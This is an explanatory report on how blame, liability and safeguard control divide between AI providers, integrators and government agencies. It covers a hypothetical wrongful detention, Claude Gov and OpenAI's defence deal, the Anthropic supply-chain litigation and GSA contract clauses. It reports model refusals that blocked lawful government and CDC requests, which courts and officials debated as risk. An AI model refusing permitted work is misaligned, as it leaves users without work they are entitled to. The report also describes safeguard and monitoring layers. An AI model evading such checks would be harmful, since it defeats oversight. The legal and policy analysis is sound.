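# Dividing responsibility between AI providers and government agencies when AI-assisted decisions cause harm

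## What is the problem of divided responsibility?

Divided responsibility arises when two or more organisations each control part of a process that harms someone, and each can plausibly blame another. This happens routinely when governments use artificial intelligence. A private company trains and runs the model, a public agency acts on the output, and the person affected deals only with the agency.

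A hypothetical case shows how responsibility is divided. Detectives at a law-enforcement agency upload the files on a string of burglaries to a general-purpose AI model that a company hosts on its own servers. The model's summary identifies a man in one witness statement as a suspect in another report, but they are different people with the same surname. An officer reads the summary and detains the man, who spends a week in a cell before anyone checks.

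The company sets the rules for which requests the model refuses and runs the monitoring meant to catch abuse. The agency, which may be a federal agency or a city police department, writes the instructions that accompany the files, sets the standard of proof, and decides whether to detain someone. Even when the mistake is the same, a suit against the United States follows different rules and meets different defences than a suit against a city.

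*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, takes its definitions of these two roles from the EU's AI Act. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. A public body that uses a system on other people is a deployer. Agencies often buy a product that one firm has built on another firm's model, so the study also uses the label "upstream provider" for whoever supplied the component that failed. For questions of liability, it is simpler to call the model's maker the provider whether the agency buys from it directly or through another firm.

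### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote the standard account of this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) rejected the two usual responses, which assign responsibility by rank or spread it over the whole group, arguing that both distort what responsibility means. Thompson preferred to ask whether each individual official helped cause the outcome and acted willingly.

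Those questions rule out more excuses than one might expect. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses the familiar excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excused one person, it would excuse everyone else who could say the same, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is not a much better excuse, because executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. So the provider's managers aren't excused because they had never heard of this detective or this file, if they should have known that a model reading case files will sometimes confuse two people.

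Thompson conceded that blaming individuals has limits. After a large organisational failure, one can find everyone who made a mistake and blame each in proportion, but the harm can still be much greater than their mistakes combined.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing and listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how each barrier applies to systems that learn from data.

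The problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many people, has grown worse. In ordinary software, separate teams write separate parts, those parts depend on other people's programs, and the hardware can fail. Machine learning adds the people who chose the data, those who turned a vague goal into a measurable task, and those who picked the version that scored best on some metric. It also adds general-purpose models, which one company trains and others apply to jobs the maker never specified.

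The second barrier is "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable. This excuse has become more credible because a statistical system will make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy, whose developers can dismiss each missed tumour as one of the expected 6%. A provider with a published error rate could describe the week in the cell in the same way. But what people accept as inevitable changes. Many researchers chose to treat discriminatory outputs as a problem to fix, when they could have dismissed them as a bug.

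The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions and cannot be held responsible. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that vendors cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that some blame users for misusing a system when the vendors never made its proper use clear. This shifting of blame to users matters a good deal for officials who sign off on a machine's output.

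An AI model differs from a large bureaucracy in one way. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that training combines the judgments of many contributors into a single set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A flaw in any of those judgments then reaches every deployment at once, unless a later check catches it. If the model tends to merge the records of people who share a surname, every department using it has the same problem.

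### Knowledge on one side, authority on the other

Thompson noticed that within organisations, the people who know about a defect often lack the power to fix it, and the people who could fix it often don't know about it, though they usually should. In a single organisation, someone near the top has authority over both groups and can, at least in principle, order the engineers to speak up and the field staff to stop.

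No such person exists in the detention case. The provider can measure how often its model confuses names, but it cannot release a prisoner and may never see the case file. The agency can release prisoners, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Each also has legitimate reasons to withhold information, since the company wants to protect trade secrets and the police want to protect an investigation. They share information only when a contract or law requires it, or when someone volunteers it.

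Thompson uses the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a case study of responsibility divided among several firms and government agencies. The explosion killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. BP's managers had approved riskier pipes than the company's own standards called for. Halliburton had used a cementing procedure with known flaws. Transocean, which operated the rig, had skipped a certification step that might have caught problems with the equipment. When the rig blew up, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. Several government agencies shared oversight, but none had overall authority, and the main one was responsible for both promoting and policing drilling.

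European AI law divides responsibility in a similar way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) examines privacy harms from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess risks continuously, but they typically can't see the harms in a particular deployment. Those closer to the harm have duties concerning data, but these apply mostly before the system goes live. It is therefore unclear who must catch privacy problems that appear during use.

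One response is to give the final say to whoever suffers when things go wrong. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns that a provider with control over individual decisions would have "authority without consequence". Wang would leave final authority over each action with the deployer, because it bears the results. Wang is also promoting a governance scheme built on that principle, which is a reason to give the argument somewhat less weight. A bigger problem is that the argument fits a business better than a police force. A company that botches a procurement decision loses its own money. In the detention case, the detained man bears the consequence, and the agency may be legally protected from paying for it.

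### Four meanings of "responsible"

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "responsibility" for four different things. The first is causal contribution, a factual matter of whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or omission. The second is moral blame, which requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider the likely consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. The third is legal liability, which concerns who must compensate the victim. The fourth is the duty to prevent the next such harm, which can fall on people who had nothing to do with the last one. The encyclopedia entry cautions that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that attention to liability alone misses much of what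 is useful in the idea of responsibility.

The four behave differently when more than one party is involved.

A harm can have more than one cause. The man would have stayed free if either the model's error or the officer's decision had been absent, so both are causes. Philosophers still disagree about whether we can also say how much each contributed, such as 60% for the model and 40% for the officer.

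Blame can be shared without being reduced. An officer who skipped a check that any competent officer would make is no less careless because the provider was careless too. But facts about the officer's own position can reduce the officer's blame. For example, if the provider knew about the confusion of names and hid it, the officer has a better excuse for not knowing about it.

Being liable for a loss is different from ending up paying for it. Under some rules, a court can hold each of two wrongdoers liable for the whole loss. But if the man's loss comes to $100,000, he collects $100,000 in compensation, and each dollar the company ends up paying is a dollar the agency does not. Liability is the only one of the four that involves dividing a fixed total, which is probably why people talk about the other three as if they did too.

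Two parties can also each hold the same preventive duty in full. For example, both the provider and the agency could have a duty to test for confusion between people with similar names. In practice, such a duty is easy to neglect when nobody in particular is assigned to carry it out. Thompson therefore wants named overseers who are independent, know the organisation well, and take the blame if they fail to watch it. Thompson admits that this involves still more people, but their job would be precisely defined. It is also hard to find overseers who are both independent and knowledgeable, because the people who know an industry best tend to come from it.

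### The legal vocabulary

Tort law lets people sue over wrongful injuries other than broken contracts. Damages are the money a court orders the losing side to pay. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes a foreseeable kind of harm. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it caused even if nobody proves carelessness. Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, sometimes under strict liability and sometimes under a test close to negligence. A wrongly detained person may also have a separate constitutional claim.

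*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that negligence requires the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but does not require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it would come about. On that reasoning, an AI system's unpredictability is part of the risk a deployer takes on and is not in itself a defence.

Strict liability looks attractive where the involvement of many parties makes fault hard to prove. Cooper and colleagues favour it for a range of such harms because it moves the "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent it. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues, about regulatory duties generally, that placing them all on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting a technical system for tracing liability, also think that liability nobody can manage or insure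 against would discourage use. Strict liability is also hard to assign in the detention case because the provider is better placed to prevent the error, but the agency is better placed to prevent the arrest.

### Four kinds of failure

Which rule fits depends on what went wrong, and the same week in the same cell could come about in four ways.

The cause could be a defective model. The two men's files give different dates of birth, but the model merges the files anyway, as it regularly does with similar ones. The agency can work around the flaw once it knows about it, but only the provider can fix the model.

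The fault could be a missing or weak safeguard. Suppose the provider's own rules bar the model from singling out a criminal suspect without a warning to verify, but the filter fails to trigger and monitoring misses months of such requests. The model may be as accurate as any on the market, but the complaint is that a safeguard should have stood between its answer and the officer. Who was responsible for that depends on who controls the safeguards. California is already pressing a complaint of this general type, though outside government use. Blycha and colleagues recount that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

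Misuse by the agency is the simplest to describe. The officer treats a summary marked "possible match, verify identity" as proof. Or the detectives instruct the model to name one suspect in every case, and it names one even when the evidence is thin.

Responsibility is especially hard to divide when harm comes from an interaction between the provider's model and the agency's software. For example, the software might cut long files into pieces before sending them to the model, so that the dates of birth end up in a different piece from the witness statement. If the provider had tested the model only on whole files, and the agency had tested its software only on short ones, both tests could have succeeded, and neither side could have found the fault alone. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* distinguishes this kind of case, in which harm comes from a combination of factors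 that nobody anticipated, from the many-hands problem proper.

The classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability among the causes. Patients might have survived any one of these without the others. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a set of teaching materials, notes that the operator could not see that a patient was in trouble because the treatment-room camera was unplugged. It concludes that safety was a property of the whole system of people and equipment rather than of the machine.

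Failures caused by interactions are also the hardest to investigate. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that establishing this link is difficult when the model, tools and settings together caused the harm and each party holds only part of the record. If both sides took reasonable care, the detained man's negligence claim fails against both, and he bears the loss unless some form of strict liability applies.

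The technology does not fix the boundaries between the four. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if the maker of a general-purpose model leaves its intended use vague, the maker may bear some of the blame for a bad use. If the provider's documentation does not mention criminal investigations, the agency's lawyers will call the confusion of surnames a defect, and the provider's will call it misuse.

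## Who controls the safeguards in government AI deployments?

Responsibility for a missing safeguard, whether the provider's or the agency's, depends on who could have switched it on. In the detention case, the company hosts the model on its own servers, so it can monitor and block requests. The same company might be unable to monitor a model running on a classified government network.

"Safeguards" covers several things, and different people can control each of them. Training shapes what a model tends to do or refuse. Live filters are separate programs that check requests and answers as they pass and can stop them. Monitoring keeps a record for someone to review. Usage terms are promises in a contract. The word also covers staff access (whether the company's employees can see or change the running system) and updates (who decides when a new version replaces the old one).

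Two arrangements with the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) are public enough to examine layer by layer.

### Anthropic's Claude Gov

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplies a version called Claude Gov for national security work. The U.S. Department of War has used it since March 2025. The best public account of how it works is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an August 27 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed.

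The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, live safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy prohibits certain uses. On Claude Gov, the only live safeguard left was a tool that gave prompts a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the tool could not block a request or change the model's behaviour.

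Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not directly see how the Department used the model. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to track Americans in bulk, and the model had not refused, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else.

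After delivery, a deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model that replaces the old one entirely. Cloud companies and the Department test the replacement before the Department uses it. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

Most of these facts come from declarations that Anthropic filed, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the evidence is about as good as it gets for a classified deployment without an outside audit. The government had the system on its own networks and every incentive to contradict the company, yet it offered no rebuttal and backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a backdoor.

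### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Department of War on February 27, 2026. The company's account of it, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), was written partly to defend the deal and quotes only selected clauses of the contract.

By this account, OpenAI kept much more technical control than Anthropic had. The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). OpenAI has full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and checks around the model, and it runs and updates the classifiers, programs that sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the Department, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", but the company does not define that phrase or say whether those researchers can stop anything.

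The wording of OpenAI's contract is more permissive than the technical setup. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so this limit depends partly on a policy the Department writes itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, and that later changes will not loosen it. But in the clauses OpenAI published, only the weapons directive has a version date.

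On March 2 the company announced additional language under which the Department would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" leaves a gap because it does not cover cases where the system collects more information about Americans than the user intended. According to Judge Lin's order, one of Anthropic's stated worries was that Claude might do this.

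| Layer | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, by its own description |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model | OpenAI trains the model and won't supply one without safety training |
| Live filters | None that can block a request | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Monitoring | A tool records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI says it can verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines |
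| Usage terms | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare, enforceable only as a contract | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that mostly refer to existing law |
| Staff access | None to the running model or its prompts | Cleared engineers and safety researchers work alongside the Department |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a replacement, which cloud companies and the Department test before use | OpenAI updates the filters but doesn't say who approves a new model |

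Anthropic's agreement had stricter wording than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing it. OpenAI says it can enforce its looser terms, and claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff. The two companies compete for the same customer, so neither is a good judge of the other. A better test would be whether OpenAI's filters ever block something the Department wants, and what happens if they do.

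It isn't clear that any filter in either arrangement would have helped the man in the cell. Companies build filters to catch forbidden uses, and summarising a burglary file isn't forbidden. Confusing surnames is a flaw to address through training and through testing before use. The Department did part of that testing itself on Claude Gov, so it would have had its own chance to find the flaw.

### The 2026 dispute

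In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. Judge Lin recounts that the Department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

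On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that told officials to put an any-lawful-use term into every Department contract for AI services. A provider that accepts this term lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, even if the provider's own policy forbids it.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. The company had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It's hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

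Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations were dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Department's lead negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said he thought they were "very close."

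Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the difference between them decided the litigation. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a similar list, but it covers "any person" and ends with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic also sued there.

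### Two courts, two answers

In the California case, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The government's written rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. That fear had little basis because there was no backdoor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but said it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Department's own testing would fail to catch a tampered model. Lin held that the Department was free to choose a different vendor but could not treat a company as a saboteur for criticising it.

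In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. Those restrictions had blocked government users more than once, and a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

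Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or kill switch. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on the ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the majority's answer that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Department can't keep using old ones forever. The majority also found Anthropic's motive irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI regulation.

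The two courts disagreed about the facts less than one might expect, but they interpreted some episodes very differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because that section's definition is narrower. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin treated this as a configuration problem that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix, while the majority treated such refusals as evidence of risk.

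Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the 2018 law show that "manipulate" means something subversive and deceptive, and so doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says instead that Henderson argued Anthropic did fall within the law's definition. The Clearinghouse probably left out a "not", since that argument would have been a reason to join the majority. Its account also doesn't fit Henderson's remarks in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the judge told the lawyers there was no evidence of maliciousness.

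The majority has a fair textual point, because Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "adversary", but its reading is too broad. Every AI company shapes its models through training, so every one could "manipulate" its product in this sense, and the Secretary alone would decide which companies lose their contracts. Anthropic makes this objection in its October 13 petition for rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, while the legislative history suggests Congress had other threats in mind.

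The designation remains in force for now. On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who should decide how an agency uses a model?

The government's best argument is that officers who plan an operation around a tool need to know it will work in an emergency, and a supplier's restriction that is open to interpretation makes this uncertain. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a commander could reasonably object even to having to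 call. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief on the government's side, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The government's side also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not a company's chief executive.

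Anthropic's best argument is that a model may often fail at a task for which an agency can lawfully use it. The company that built the model may know this before anyone else does. In a January email, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Department's expertise in running operations. Amodei also said publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

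That argument supports the restriction on targeting much better than the one on mass surveillance. Whether Claude can choose targets reliably is a technical question on which Anthropic has expertise, although the Department can run its own tests. The objection to mass surveillance was partly technical, but mostly it was that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". That may well be true, but it is a claim about what the law ought to be, and a company has no special authority to settle it. The company does have the ordinary freedom not to sell. Wang's rule, that whoever bears the consequences should have the final say, is no more help here than in the detention case.

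Both sides accepted that the Department could buy from another provider, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The practical question is therefore how much a provider should lose by refusing. If it loses only one contract, it can accept that and keep its limits. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could take away 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Few companies would keep a restriction if it meant losing that much. According to Axios, the other model-makers had already accepted the Department's standard.

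### Control as protection and as exposure

A provider therefore faces a dilemma in deciding how much control to keep. More control gives it more chances to prevent harm. If OpenAI's filters work as described, for example, the company can catch a prohibited use that Anthropic would not have seen.

But a customer can also see that control as a threat. In the Claude Gov case, Anthropic had already given up nearly all of it. It couldn't see prompts, block them or switch anything off, yet the D.C. Circuit still found a risk in its remaining control over training. No provider can give that up and still supply new models. Signing the any-lawful-use term might not have helped either. The government said in a court filing that, regardless of contractual rights, Anthropic could still secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. By that logic, OpenAI would pose a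 larger risk than Anthropic did, because it runs live filters on the Department's requests. The Department signed with OpenAI anyway, which suggests that trust in the company, or its willingness to agree, mattered more than the amount of technical control.

Control can also lead to liability. Someone suing a provider for negligence would try to show that the company could have foreseen and prevented the harm. OpenAI has written that it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it is "confident" its models cannot power mass surveillance or autonomous weapons under the agreement. Those statements reassure the public, but they could also help a plaintiff. Anthropic could respond to a similar suit that it had no way of seeing what the Department did, but that would help only against a claim about monitoring. It would still have to defend how it trained the model. A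 vendor that makes its own choices about how a system runs may also find it harder to argue that it only followed the government's instructions. The spyware maker NSO Group, for example, had to answer in court for its own part in running its product.

Together, these pressures give a provider an incentive to know less about how an agency uses its model. A provider that accepts any lawful use, hands over the model and keeps no way to monitor it would satisfy the agency and weaken one argument against it in a lawsuit. But it would also remove the only non-government check on misuse.

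Claude Gov's risk scores suggest a possible compromise. The tool already produced a record that the provider couldn't see or use to interfere. If the agency had to preserve that record and disclose it after a complaint, an inspector or court could reconstruct what happened without giving the company a veto over operations. This wouldn't prevent the first harm, and it would depend on the agency keeping honest logs, but it would avoid the Department's main objection to provider control.

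### The company in the middle

The Department often didn't get Claude from Anthropic directly. It used Claude Gov through partner platforms, and defence contractors built Claude into their own products. Judge Lin notes that it was the Department's platform partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's two limits therefore reached the Department through another company's contract. Michael's memo refers to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". A prime contractor is the firm that holds the main contract with an agency, and other suppliers work under it as subcontractors.

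A provider that cannot see how a customer uses its model has few ways to find out other than asking the vendor between them, and the customer may hold the question against it. For example, an Anthropic executive asked one of the Department's software vendors about the use of Claude in an overseas operation discussed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion. Bot Mutiny reports, from press accounts in the court record, that the vendor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

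The effects of a dispute also spread through intermediaries. On March 5 the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Department. An internal State Department message told staff to "strip them out as a sub". One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

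An intermediary also makes the detention case harder. Suppose the police buy a case-management product from a software firm that sends the files to the provider's model. The firm writes the standing instructions, splits up long files and decides whether the officer sees the model's warning to "verify identity". The provider's monitoring may show only the firm's account, not that a police department is using the product. If the warning never reached the officer's screen, the provider can say that its model produced one, the police can say that they never saw it, and the firm can say that nobody told it to pass warnings on.

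## What do government contracts make each side answer for?

If the software firm between the AI provider and the agency drops a "verify identity" warning before it reaches the officer's screen, the firm's contract determines whether it broke a promise. Federal AI contracts take many of their terms from White House policy, which binds agencies directly but binds vendors only through what agencies write into their contracts.

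### The White House memoranda

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely impact before using it, then monitor it, train staff, make sure a human can intervene, and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum presumes that identifying criminal suspects is high-impact, so a federal agency in the detention case would have to meet all these requirements unless its chief AI officer had waived them in writing. The agency might still argue that the officer's judgment,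 not the model's summary, was the principal basis for the arrest.

M-25-22 tells agencies to write contracts that let them meet those duties, with terms on testing, monitoring and data ownership. It also tells them to bar vendors from training on non-public government data without consent.

The third document, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Its two "unbiased AI principles" are that a model should be truthful and that it should be politically neutral. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the guidance added disclosure duties for contractors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

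All three memoranda appear to be in force. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, quoted M-25-22 as the administration's policy in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Will (2026) reported in October, in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the executive order still binds agencies. But M-25-21 exempts national security systems, which leaves out classified deployments such as Claude Gov, and none of the three governs a city police department. They are instructions from the White House to its own agencies, so the man in the cell generally can't sue an agency for ignoring one.

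### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared purchasing contracts for the whole federal government. In 2026 it wrote this policy into a standard contract clause (552.239-7001) and twice changed its position on who should answer for what.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the company holding the GSA contract responsible for every "service provider", meaning anyone who "directly or indirectly" provided, operated or licensed the AI system. This included companies with which the contractor had no agreement. The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", a civilian version of Hegseth's January memorandum. It barred the system from refusing requests because of a company's discretionary policies, but did not require the contractor to retrain the model.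 A company would apparently have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful requests, but would not have had to remove refusals trained into the model.

Contractors objected, and GSA published a very different draft on June 17. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the new draft removed the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, and allowed the government to use the system only for the purposes and work defined in the contract.

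The June draft replaced the catch-all "service provider" with four roles, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. A developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model. An operator hosts and runs it. An integrator adapts it to a particular use, which includes writing its standing instructions and setting up guardrails. A service provider delivers the finished product to government users. Each role had its own "flow-down" clause, a set of duties that the main contractor had to copy into its contracts with the companies below it.

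The industry disagreed about which role should bear responsibility. BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued that the clause should bind developers and exclude most service providers. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The contractors' group PSC (2026) called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each proposal would have moved duties away from companies like the ones making it.

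GSA mostly sided with Nvidia. At the end of September it issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its standing regulations before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, and a rulemaking with public comment is to follow. The text no longer defines the four roles. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it binds the main contractor and passes duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that this covers only subcontractors doing work such as designing, deploying or monitoring the model.

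| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies in the chain | Contractor answers for every service provider | Four roles, each with its own duties | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data; contractor uses "best efforts" to vet them |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Contractor must ensure the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
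| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contractor pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

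The new test is simpler to apply than the four roles, but under it the clause may not cover a company that trains a model, hands it over and never handles the data, even though only that company can correct the model. This gives developers one more reason to know little about how agencies use their products. The main contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, but it may have trouble doing so if the developer isn't required to tell it about such changes.

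### Applying the four roles to the detention

The June roles are still useful for finding gaps, even though GSA dropped them. When the police buy through a software firm, the AI company is the developer and the operator, and the software firm is the integrator and the service provider. The developer answers for a model that merges two men's records, and the integrator answers for the missing warning and the decision to cut long files into pieces.

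If the agency buys the model directly and writes the instructions itself, it is doing the integrator's job, but flow-down clauses don't cover it because they bind companies. For the same reason, none of the four roles covers an officer who treats "possible match" as proof. Even among the companies, it is hard to assign responsibility for harm caused by an interaction between their parts, because the developer and the integrator can each show that they tested their own part.

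A more basic gap is that the clause protects the government's data but does little for the people the data describes. The March draft required vendors to report an "incident" within 72 hours, but it took that term from federal information-security law, where it mainly covers threats to information and computer systems. A false match that gets a man jailed probably doesn't qualify. The duty to preserve logs for 90 days also began with a security incident, so it would not have preserved the record of the detectives' request. Pullin and colleagues found the reporting and preservation rules unchanged in June.

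Both drafts also barred vendors from using government data to train or improve their models. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means the developer couldn't fix the model by training it on the files that exposed the fault. It would have to make up its own test files about people who share a surname.

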